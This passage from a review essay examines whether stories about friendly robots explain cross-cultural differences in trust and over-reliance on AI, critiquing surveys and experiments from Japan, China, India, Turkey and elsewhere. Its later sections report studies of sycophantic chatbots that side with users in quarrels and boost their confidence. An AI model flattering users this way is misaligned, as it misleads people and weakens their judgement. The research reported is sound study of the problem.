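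*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* analysed about a million social media discussions of chatbots and voice assistants in China and the United States, rather than asking people to imagine conversations. Chinese users tended to treat the assistants as a source of enjoyment and wrote about them mostly positively, while Americans treated them more as tools and had mixed feelings. In both countries, people who perceived an assistant as warm felt better about it. But people who post about chatbots are not a representative sample of either country.

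The East Asian results are relevant to over-reliance mainly when the user wants company. A person who looks forward to talking with a chatbot will probably give it more opportunities to flatter them. None of these surveys measured whether that person also accepts more factual errors, such as wrong dates.

### How good is the research on culture and trust?

Most of the studies so far measured liking or unease. Few measure trust in robots across cultures, and those are not very strong. In *Mapping trust and cultural dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Cirasa and Conti reviewed the literature from 2015 to mid-2025 and found only seven articles that assessed both trust and culture. They may have missed some, because their search initially found 104 articles, which seems low for a decade of abstracts that pair robots with either trust or culture.

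None of the seven studies put participants in contact with an actual robot. In five, people watched videos or simulations, and in two they only answered questions. Three of the seven examined whether people would comply with requests from robot peacekeepers, some of them armed, in a virtual environment. Obeying an armed robot is an unusual kind of reliance because people may do it out of fear, whereas a friendly story would teach them not to fear robots.

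Cirasa and Conti also report that researchers rarely defined trust and mostly treated culture as nationality. Five of the studies only compared samples from different countries or groups. The other two used Hofstede's model, which describes national cultures with dimensions such as individualism and the avoidance of uncertainty. Neither approach records which stories participants know, so Japanese participants who love *Doraemon* and those who hate it are counted as the same culture.

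The studies vary widely in size. One compared 18 people in Saudi Arabia with 18 in the United Kingdom, too few to detect any but a very large difference. Another surveyed 1,341 health or social care workers from 19 countries and found opposition or uncertainty about care robots in every cultural group. In the smaller study, people trusted a robot guide dog for blind people more than a robot in healthcare. The task may therefore matter as much as the country, and a survey that asks about "robots" or "AI" in general leaves each respondent to imagine a task.

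### Trust in 47 countries

Large surveys of trust in AI allow comparisons between countries. In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, described earlier, 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems. The figure was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

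Most people do not trust AI, yet most users fail to check it. The difference in who was asked may partly explain this, since the two questions went to different groups and people who use AI at work are probably more trusting than average. But people can also rely on a system they doubt, for example when they have a deadline to meet.

The 66% counts people who skipped a check, perhaps once and perhaps on something trivial. Most of the unchecked answers may well have been right, so the figure is not a rate of over-reliance. The 56% is closer to one because it refers to actual errors, but it includes only those that people noticed and were willing to admit. Employees who check more carefully would discover more of their mistakes, so their country could look worse on this question.

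Nobody can directly test whether the most trusting countries have the friendliest fiction, because no researcher has scored the stories of 47 countries for friendliness. Even with such scores, a sample of 47 countries would reliably reveal a relationship only if it were fairly strong, and the researcher would still have to separate it from the effect of income. The limited evidence favours income and experience as explanations, because trust is higher in emerging economies, while Japan, despite its stories about friendly robots, is among the more sceptical countries.

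One objection is that stories cross borders. *Doraemon*, a series about a kind robot cat, has long been popular on children's television in India and China as well as Japan, so it may have influenced far more people than a count of each country's own fiction would suggest. This would rescue the claim only if researchers could show that Indian or Chinese viewers who loved the series trust AI more than those who never saw it, and they have not studied this.

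Yam and colleagues cite other signs of warm attitudes to AI in Asia. Korean doctors and medical students, for example, were generally positive about AI in healthcare, and workers in a field experiment in China thought an algorithm assigned tasks more fairly than a human did. Neither result comes with a Western comparison, and the second could be explained without any warmth towards robots. Workers who suspect their boss of favouritism could prefer an algorithm because they expect it to be impartial, which is trust in its integrity rather than its benevolence.

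### Faith and self-blame in India

*"Because AI is 100% right and safe"* (Kapania and colleagues, 2022) examines high trust in AI in India, using interviews with 32 people and a survey of 459. Of the survey respondents, 79.2% indicated that they would accept decisions made by AI. The researchers describe this as AI authority, which is close to uncalibrated trust. They mean that people regard AI as entitled to influence what they do, despite lacking adequate evidence of what it is capable of.

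Kapania and colleagues identify four attitudes that follow from this authority and leave users vulnerable: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. These would affect reliance differently. Faith increases it from the start, because the user doesn't wait for proof that the system works. Forgiveness need not increase it, since a person can forgive an error and still check next time. Gratitude may discourage people from complaining, which would lead developers to overestimate how well their system works.

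Self-blame could do the most lasting damage to calibration, because it changes what people learn from experience. Suppose an assistant gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and a user notices all 20 errors but blames half of them on badly worded questions. The user counts only ten failures and concludes that the assistant is 90% reliable. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, checking a hundred answers removed almost all of the difference between a trusting user and a doubtful one. But users who blame themselves for the machine's errors could check every answer and still trust it too much.

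Stories have some part in this. Kapania and colleagues identify optimistic narratives about AI as one of four sources of its authority. These narratives include public talk about progress as well as fiction, and the other three sources don't depend on hopeful stories. The interviews can show that people draw on such narratives when they explain their confidence, but not how much less confident they would have been without them. The case of the Japanese roboticists also shows that such explanations are not always reliable.

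The research had no Western comparison group, and 459 respondents are a very small sample for a country the size of India. It is also easier for people to accept AI decisions in a survey than to accept one that costs them money. The research predates ChatGPT, so most participants had probably never had a fluent conversation with a machine or noticed one confidently stating something false.

Participants who knew stories about killer robots found them far-fetched, but most of the students in Budapest considered the same kind of plot exaggerated but partly plausible. So a frightening story can affect people differently, and those who already think well of AI may not believe it. The same should hold for stories about kind machines, since someone who dismisses the Terminator as fiction has no obvious reason to treat Doraemon as evidence about a loan decision.

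## Experiments on trust and reliance in several countries and languages

Survey respondents may each picture a different robot, but an experiment can give everyone the same machine and record what they do with it. Only a few research teams have done this in more than one country. Some measured how much money people would entrust to an AI, which is very different from Ana's wrong deadline. Others came closer to that case by recording whether people took a machine's advice or checked it.

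### One chatbot in ten countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The conversations lasted about four minutes and covered everyday topics such as food, in the participants' own languages. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards they rated how humanlike it was, from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike).

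The average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, a gap of a little over half a standard deviation. Japan's place in the lower group counts against the idea that stories about robot friends make people see a person in every machine. Ratings were lower in the richer countries, as trust was in the 47-country survey. Experience with AI doesn't obviously explain the gap, because people who had used AI a lot gave much the same ratings as people who had not.

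The researchers formed the two groups after seeing the averages, so the division between them looks sharper than it should. The correlation between ratings and a country's cultural distance from the United States was 0.52, but with only ten countries it was not statistically significant. People in different countries may also use a five-point scale differently, and GPT-4o may sound more natural in some languages than in others.

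The participants' own words are more informative than their ratings. On the questionnaire, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious. But when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, consciousness, warmth, morality and a soul each came up in fewer than 0.5% of responses. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22% how fast it replied. These percentages are rough because an AI model coded the responses, and the two people who checked a sample often disagreed with each other. Still, the contrast suggests that many people credit a chatbot with a mind only when asked about it. Participants paid more attention to how the chatbot conversed than to the loyalty and kindness that make fictional robots lovable.

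### A more humanlike chatbot and 100 points

The second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested different versions of a chatbot with 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. One group used a version with humanlike surface features, including a human emoji, a name such as Alex, casual language, and replies that varied in speed and length. Another used a sociable version that showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. A third group got both changes and a fourth got neither.

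The two changes together raised the humanlike rating by 0.39 points, a little over half the gap between the two groups of countries, but did not raise ratings of intelligence or competence. The paper's abstract describes the rise in anthropomorphism as reliable across all the countries, but in Egypt, India and Japan it was not statistically significant.

Participants then played a trust game for real money. Each had 100 points and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to send back. Someone who sent 50 points would finish with 125 if the AI returned 75, or with 50 if it returned nothing. The number of points a person sends measures trust, because they lose points if the AI returns fewer than they sent.

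People sent practically the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. About 600 people used each version, enough for a further test to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more in either direction. This null result is therefore much more informative than most from framing experiments. Self-reported trust did not rise overall either.

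The game's instructions limit what it can show about friendly machines, though. A trust game is in principle a good test of whether people expect benevolence, since sending points only makes sense if the other player will be generous or fair. But the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so anyone who took this literally had reason to send nothing, however charming the chatbot had been. A humanlike design might still raise trust in an ordinary assistant, which comes without such a warning.

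The game also doesn't test whether people believe false claims, since the experiment included no planted errors. A person may refuse to give points to a selfish chatbot and still trust its cooking advice. The participants were unusually attentive, because the researchers excluded 874 people who failed an attention check, and people who don't read instructions carefully may not read answers carefully either.

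People who talked to the most humanlike version of the chatbot did send more messages, by a quarter of a standard deviation. The chatbot also wrote more, though it wasn't instructed to, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that each side prompted the other to write more. Khadpe and colleagues also saw longer conversations when people expected a warm chatbot.

### Opposite results in Brazil and Japan

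The overall result may combine opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, a more humanlike chatbot raised participants' self-reported trust and made them more likely to see it as a friend and to want to use it again. In Japan, all three measures fell among people who used the version with humanlike surface features but without the sociable manner.

The results for individual countries are weak evidence. Each version had about 100 participants per country, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations but not a smaller one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also estimated the effects of three designs on six outcomes in six countries, 108 estimates in all. If no design had any effect anywhere, about five of these would still look statistically significant. The researchers call the country results exploratory. They wrote their analysis plan before collecting the data,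 but an upload problem kept them from registering it in time.

If the Japanese result is real, one possible explanation is the disappointment mechanism. The researchers suggest that familiarity with humanlike machines raises people's expectations and makes them quicker to notice a fake, which would mean that Japan's many fictional robots make people there harder to please. Participants may also have just found the wording rude, without comparing the assistant to any robot. The version that did badly used slang and emojis without any warmth, and because Japanese marks politeness in its grammar, casual language from a stranger can easily sound rude.

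### Fair treatment of machines in Japan

Another experiment with money seems at first to support Japan's reputation. For *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play one of two games in 2021. They compared the results with those of 604 people who had played the same games in the United States for an earlier study.

One experiment used a simpler trust game. The first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Participants played against either a person or an AI. The researchers said that the AI was being developed to be as sensitive to the results of its decisions as people are.

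| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First players who trusted a human | 68% | 74% |
| First players who trusted an AI | 79% | 78% |
| Second players who shared with a human | 66% | 75% |
| Second players who shared with an AI | 56% | 34% |

Most American participants took everything from an AI that had trusted them, but they rarely did this to a person. Most Japanese participants shared with both AIs and people. Participants who exploited the AI felt guiltier in Japan (2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6) than in the United States (0.7).

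The first player has to risk trusting the AI, and in that role the two countries were nearly level, at 79% and 78%. The second player moves after the AI and decides only whether to treat it fairly, so a difference there doesn't show that Japanese people trust machines more.

Karpus and colleagues also asked participants to predict what the other player would do. Across both games, 57% in Japan and 63% in the United States expected the AI to cooperate, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the Japanese participants treated machines better than the Americans did, but did not expect more benevolence from them. If Japanese fiction has had an effect here, it may have taught people that robots deserve kindness, a natural lesson to draw from Astro Boy, in which the robot's maker sells him. People who learned that lesson could still check a deadline that an AI assistant gave them.

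The other game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and each is tempted to cheat. In Japan, about the same share of players cooperated with an AI as with a human (42% and 41%). In the United States, 36% cooperated with an AI and 49% with a human.

The abstract's claim that the exploitation of machines is "absent in Japan" is too strong. Second players there shared with the AI ten percentage points less often than with humans, and the researchers calculate that they had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. Their evidence that Japanese and American participants differ is better than their evidence that Japanese participants treat humans and machines alike. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019), an earlier experiment with Japanese and American participants, also suggests a weaker contrast.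 People cooperated less with machines than with humans, but the ethnicity of the machine's virtual face could reduce this bias in both groups.

### Robot advice in China and the United States

*When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which Chinese and American participants made decisions with a robot that gave recommendations. The robot stated its advice explicitly to some participants and implied it to others. The researchers measured how much people changed their decisions in response, not just how often they agreed with the robot.

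The Chinese participants had more negative attitudes to the robot and relied on its advice less, whereas Chinese respondents were the most enthusiastic in the later surveys on chatbots. These results don't contradict each other, because Chinese technology changed rapidly in the decade between them, and the earlier results were about a robot colleague rather than a chatbot companion. But together they make it hard to argue that old stories or beliefs have produced a fixed Chinese attitude to machines.

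People also took more notice of advice from a robot that behaved as their own culture would expect, and the Chinese participants responded better to one that communicated implicitly. A researcher who used only the explicit robot could have mistaken their dislike of its bluntness for distrust of robots. The same problem could affect any comparison that gives people in two countries the same assistant, including the one with Alex.

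To show which country's users are better calibrated, an experiment also has to include known errors.

### Drones in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

*The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) compared trust in automation among 360 students, 120 each from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Each student supervised five simulated drones. When a drone reached its destination, software marked any suspected target in a blurry picture, with a colour showing how likely a target was. The student could attack, declare the place safe, or first wait three seconds for a sharper picture. The software was wrong in at least a fifth of cases, and students learned after each decision whether they had been right.

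| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation beforehand (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Pictures checked | 48% | 51% | 42% |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Followed the software into an error, just after its first failure | 33% | 34% | 45% |

The Turkish students trusted automation least, but they also checked it least and over-relied on it most after its first failure. If higher trust in a country meant more over-reliance there, they should have over-relied least. Anyone using a trust survey to predict which of the three groups would over-rely most would have picked the wrong one.

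Chien and colleagues interpret the results with a theory that sorts cultures by where people's sense of worth comes from. In "dignity" cultures such as the United States, it comes from within. In "face" cultures such as Taiwan, it comes from a person's standing in a stable hierarchy, and in "honor" cultures such as Turkey, from a reputation that a person must defend. The theory correctly predicted the Turkish students' low initial trust, but it also predicted that they would be more vigilant than the Americans, when in fact they were less vigilant.

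Practice with computers, rather than honour, could explain part of this. The Turkish students used a computer for about 18 hours a week, the Americans for 25 and the Taiwanese for 31. Someone who finds the controls harder has less attention left for checking the software, whatever they think of it. Workload mattered in the experiment, because students accepted more of the software's alarms when the drones flew faster. The students also came from one university in each country, and the Americans studied information science while the others studied business.

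The students also had a navigation task, which the same team describes in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (2020). When two drones were about to come too close, a planner offered to change a route. Some students had to accept or refuse the new route without seeing it. In this group, the Taiwanese accepted about 11 routes on average, while the Americans and Turks accepted between five and six.

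The planner never made a mistake, and only one alert in ten was a false alarm, so accepting every route would have prevented all the near-collisions between drones while adding a few needless detours. By that standard the Taiwanese students were the best calibrated of the three groups, and the others relied on the planner too little. Chien and colleagues nevertheless call the Taiwanese behaviour automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine because it seems authoritative. The same readiness to agree would have been dangerous with the target software, which was much less reliable.

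A change to the display made more difference than nationality. When the software also highlighted where the drones were about to meet, showing what the planner was responding to, the Americans and Turks accepted about 13 routes, more than twice as many as before.

Trust predicted behaviour mainly when students could not see the reason for a new route. In that condition, the correlation between trust and the number of accepted routes was 0.44 in Turkey, 0.27 in the United States and 0.17 in Taiwan. If these figures are right, a story that raised everyone's trust by the same amount would change behaviour more in Turkey than in Taiwan. But Chien and colleagues had only about 30 students per country in this condition and measured each twice, so the difference between 0.44 and 0.17 could easily be due to chance. The results also illustrate the ecological fallacy, because the most trusting country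 did not over-rely most on the target software, even though the more trusting students within Turkey and the United States accepted more routes.

The team predicted that beliefs about the software's purpose or benevolence would matter more to the Taiwanese than to the others, and the data did not support this. This was a poor test, however, because the "purpose" part of the questionnaire doesn't measure expected benevolence. One of its three statements is about feeling confident in the software's performance, and another is about always being able to rely on it. A person could agree strongly with both while thinking that the software had no intentions, or bad ones.

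### The same people in two languages

Studies that compare countries always compare different people, whereas studies of bilingual people can compare how the same person uses an assistant in two languages. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese.

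The researchers studied epistemic markers, phrases that signal how sure a speaker is, such as "I think" or "definitely". Each participant saw difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, 30 in English and 30 in their other language. Below each question was the beginning of an AI's response, such as "It is most likely", without the answer. The participant then chose whether to use the response or look the answer up later.

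To find out how often such confidence is misplaced, the researchers asked language models thousands of multiple-choice exam questions in each language and told them to express how sure they were. GPT-4o was wrong in 11.26% of its strongly worded English answers and 14.85% of its strongly worded Japanese ones. Rathi and colleagues then multiplied two rates to get what they call overreliance risk:

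risk = P(user relies | strong wording) × P(model is wrong | strong wording)

| Language | Users rely on strong wording | GPT-4o is wrong when strongly worded | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.47% |
| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.71% |
| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.55% |
| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.72% |

A user would accept between seven and eight wrong answers out of 100 strongly worded ones in English, and about twelve in Japanese, which is nearly 1.6 times as many.

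Most of that gap comes from GPT-4o's higher error rate in Japanese. If GPT-4o had been as accurate in Japanese as in English, the Japanese risk would have been 78.91% × 11.26%, or 8.9%. Participants' greater reliance on Japanese answers therefore accounts for only about 1.4 of the 4.3 percentage points. People relied on strongly worded French answers less than on English ones, but the risk was still higher in French because GPT-4o made more errors in that language.

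### What the risk figure leaves out

The two rates come from different sets of questions, one about geography and the other from exams in more than 50 subjects. A model that gets 11% of its confident exam answers wrong may do much better or worse on capital cities. Multiplying the two rates therefore gives a rough forecast, and nobody observed a user accepting a wrong answer.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. Participants in this task could hardly distinguish between the two, because they never saw an answer. A real user who reads that the capital of Kiribati is Paris will probably reject it, however confident the wording. The risk would then be lower than the formula's estimate. It could also be higher if the model's errors are plausible and its right answers surprising.

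When instructed to say how sure it was, GPT-4o did so in 29% of its English answers and 77% of its Japanese ones, and the researchers excluded the rest. If the model expressed its confidence more often on easier or harder questions, the English and Japanese error rates are not quite comparable.

The formula covers only strongly worded answers, which are more common in some languages than in others. In English, they made up 42% of GPT-4o's answers that contained a marker. In Japanese, 59% of such answers were weakly worded, so fewer than 41% were strongly worded. For every 100 answers with a marker, an English user would accept about 3.1 strongly worded errors (42 × 7.47%). A Japanese user would accept fewer than that if strongly worded answers made up less than 27% of the total. A full calculation would also have to include errors in weakly worded answers, which participants relied on more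 in Japanese than in English.

The models date from 2024, and the error rates would need measuring again for current ones. If a newer model made half as many errors in both languages, both risks would halve and their ratio would stay the same. But errors can fall faster in one language than in another. Rathi and colleagues tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and with the smaller one the risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese, which Meta did not officially support.

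### Hedges or cultural expectations?

The English rate of 66.34% is an average over all three bilingual groups, so the table doesn't compare the same people in English and Japanese. The researchers' separate comparison of the same people in both languages is better evidence about users. Speakers of English and Japanese relied more on the AI's responses in Japanese, whether the wording was weak, moderate or strong. Speakers of English and German relied less on strong wording in German. For French and English, there was little difference between markers.

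These results fit the way each language uses such phrases. Japanese speakers add the equivalent of "I think" to many statements they don't doubt, so readers are right to ignore it. An assistant that translated its English hedges word for word would therefore sound more certain in Japanese than intended. Because hedges are so common in Japanese, a strong phrase also stands out and may seem more convincing. German writers use strong wording more freely, so it is a weaker signal of confidence.

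The language could also have changed what people expected of the machine. Some psychologists think that bilingual people take on some of the habits of a culture when they use its language. Someone who read *Doraemon* in Japanese and saw *The Terminator* in English might then think of a different robot in each language. If these expectations made people more trusting in general, that would explain why reliance rose for all three strengths of wording.

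If Japanese made people generally more trusting of AI, they should also have relied more on plain responses such as "The answer is", which have no marker. Rathi and colleagues describe a rise only for responses with a marker, which favours the explanation based on hedges. This evidence is tentative because it comes from 45 people and five plain phrases.

Researchers could separate the two explanations much better by telling half of the participants that the responses came from a human geography teacher. If people still relied more on the Japanese responses, the cause would be the language, since *Doraemon* should not increase trust in a human teacher. If the difference appeared only among participants who were told the responses came from an AI, expectations about machines would be a serious possibility, and the next step would be to ask participants which stories they grew up with.

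Another reason to rely on an assistant differently in two languages is that it may be more accurate in one of them. GPT-4o answered 81% of the exam questions correctly in English, 78% in German, 77% in Japanese and 76% in French. French and German speakers relied on plain responses slightly less in those languages than in English, which would be sensible if they had noticed the difference. Japanese speakers relied on them more in Japanese than in English, even though the model was less accurate in Japanese.

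### Nobody asked about stories

All of these experiments group people by country or language. Most of the researchers also collected some personal details, but none measured exposure to stories about machines.

| Study | What it recorded about participants | Exposure to stories |
|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Age, gender, education, religion, use of language models, resistance to digital technology | Not measured |
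| Karpus and colleagues | Age, gender, religiosity, experience of game theory or economics | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Nationality, attitudes to robots | Not part of the design |
| Chien and colleagues | Age, gender, personality, cultural values, computer use | Not measured |
| Rathi and colleagues | Proficiency in both languages | Not measured |

In the trust game by Karpus and colleagues, the Japanese and American second players still differed after the researchers accounted for religiosity. This is only weak evidence against the common idea that religion explains Japan's treatment of robots, because someone can absorb a Shinto view of objects without considering themselves religious.

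The missing question could have been a checklist of films and series, like the one Riek and colleagues gave to science fiction fans, which takes only a minute or two to fill in. A study would need roughly 2,500 people to detect an effect on reliance, according to the generous estimate from the surveys of filmgoers, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 2,400. With a checklist and a few planted errors in the chatbot's answers about food, they could have compared people within each country who grew up with different stories and seen which of them believed the errors.

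## Experiments on following wrong and flattering answers

No experiment has shown that enjoying a story about friendly machines led someone to accept a wrong answer from an AI assistant. But researchers have shown that people readily accept wrong and flattering answers from assistants that weren't introduced as friends. If people rely too much on assistants even without such an introduction, there is less over-reliance left for friendly stories to explain. Flattery is a fairer test of the claim than wrong answers, because the expectation that an assistant means well should matter most there.

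### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model giving the advice got nearly all the questions wrong.

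In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could press a button to ask the AI. A second experiment used stored wrong answers so that the AI never failed to respond, and the gap was larger, at 44% compared with 3%.

In the last experiment, participants saw the advice on the screen without asking for it. Some also gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The column of wrong answers below is the total minus the other two columns.

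| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| AI advice, no payment | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| AI advice, payment | 14% | 79% | 7% |

Right answers fell from 27% to 7%, so the advice must have led some participants to give up an answer they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants also felt surer of themselves with AI, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 without it.

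Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, so following its advice could have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the advice was too bad for that. Someone whose experience is that chatbots are right 80% of the time would expect to gain an average of six cents a question by following the advice (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) and nothing by declining. But under the payment rule, people who saw the advice lost about 39 cents on average over the six questions, and people without it lost about 4 cents. Those who followed the advice made a mistake of resolution, in Lee and See's sense, because they failed to notice that this was a task the AI does badly.

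Three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered five of the six questions correctly. The experiments therefore measure what people do with bad advice, not how often they receive it. It is also unknown whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much if the advice were usually right.

### What ten cents changed

The researchers expected payment to make people decline more often and AI advice to weaken that effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. Payment had a small or no detectable effect on how often people declined, with or without AI advice.

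Payment made people more careful with the AI. When they had to request advice, it reduced the average number of requests from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in one experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in another. In the experiment with automatic advice, wrong answers fell from 92% to 79%.

The drop of 13 percentage points probably reflects participants making more effort, because a ten-cent stake cannot make an AI seem less kind or less clever. Some participants had doubts or knew the film, but acted on this only when an error cost them money.

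People's beliefs about AI could still partly explain the other 79%. The researchers did not measure trust, and they leave open whether people stopped saying "I don't know" because they trusted the AI, because having a ready answer made it feel easy to commit to one, or because the fluent text eased their doubts.

The figures do limit how much a friendly introduction could add. The assistant had no name, and the model had instructions to answer briefly. Yet unpaid participants who saw its advice gave wrong answers 92% of the time, so a warmer attitude to AI could have raised that figure by at most eight points.

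### Distrust at two in the morning

People can also rely heavily on an assistant they do not trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students considered teaching assistants more reliable than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's reasoning and mathematics but used it anyway because it was private and available at any hour.

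Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is. The students also described how often they turn to AI, which is different from accepting its errors, and one stressed being able to check its answers. Still, more trust in the human experts went with less use of them, which is the reverse of what the claim about stories predicts.

One of the students' reasons was that they valued an adviser that would not judge them, which sounds a little like expecting the adviser to be benevolent. But someone can also feel safe from judgement because they think nobody is there to judge, which is close to the opposite of seeing the assistant as a friend.

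Most over-reliance on factual questions probably doesn't depend on people expecting machines to be friendly. A fluent, readily available answer and little reason to doubt it seem to be enough. In the trivia experiment by Chen and colleagues, people also followed most wrong answers, and a video about caring machines hardly changed how often they agreed with the assistant. Nobody knows what share of over-reliance friendly expectations explain, because no researcher has compared how people who expect goodwill from machines and people who don't respond to the same errors.

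### Flattery about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) judged language models' advice against the verdicts of strangers on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

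Three experiments then tested how such support affects people. In two of them, 1,605 Americans imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives, and the chatbot was instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

People who received the flattering replies considered themselves more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and by 25% in the real ones. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to come back for similar advice.

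These are large effects for a few minutes of reading or chatting, but part of their size comes from the comparison. Every participant was told either that they were right or that they were wrong, and no group had an impartial adviser. Flattery may have made people self-righteous, criticism may have made them contrite, or both. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people in the critical group may have come to blame themselves for something they had handled well.

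### Three chatbots and three weeks

An impartial comparison suggests that flattery is less dangerous to judgement, though still attractive. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 Americans talk briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of one chatbot. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one raised objections. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the version that agreed, compared with the third expected by chance.

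People who preferred the flattering version were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who preferred the critical version more often called its advice objective. Many people therefore wanted something from the conversation other than better advice, and did not simply mistake flattery for it.

The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. A control group used no AI, and everyone else had twelve conversations with one version of the chatbot about topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. At the end, people who used the flattering version were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less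 satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70.

Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small for any one user. The flattering chatbot did not make people more certain of their views than the neutral one did, but they reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. Flattery may therefore increase people's reliance on a chatbot without changing their beliefs much.

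In an additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but this result adds to the suspicion that their critical chatbot produced some of the gap they found.

### Thirty decisions

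Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied choices, many of them with real money at stake, rather than opinions about a quarrel or intentions to apologise, which people may not act on. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten of thirty tasks, such as dividing $3 with a stranger, investing savings or estimating a tax bill. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to boost their confidence in that leaning.

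The measure is the gap in average giving between people who lean towards generosity and people who lean the other way. Suppose that, without AI, the first group gives the stranger $2.00 on average and the second gives $0.50, a gap of $1.50. The gap grows if the chatbot pushes everyone further the way they were already leaning, and shrinks if it gives them reasons to reconsider.

The ordinary chatbot flattered users, agreeing more than it disagreed in all thirty tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the gap shrank by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts the researchers asked to predict the result before publication, 82% expected the gap to grow. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate. With the more flattering version, the gap shrank less, but choices were no more extreme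 than without AI.

The simplest explanation is that a chatbot that favors the user's view 62% of the time raises other points the rest of the time, and some of those are new to the user. Conlon and Schwardmann add that people may correct for flattery they have learned to expect. If an assistant rates every business plan two points too high, for example, a regular user reads an 8 as a 6, while a new user would believe the 8. The regular user would be misled only if the company started adding three points instead of two.

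If this is right, flattery should mislead new users most, who are also the people whose expectations from fiction should matter most. There is some evidence that flattery misleads them more, since the gap shrank less among people who used AI less than once a week. But those people also found the conversations much less useful, so perhaps they just paid less attention.

The tasks may also explain why this result is so much more reassuring than the one about quarrels, since few people's self-respect depends on how they forecast a company's earnings. The researchers found no clear difference between moral tasks and others, but dividing $3 with a stranger is very different from deciding whether to apologise to a sister.

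### Advice about a donation

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with human advisers in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

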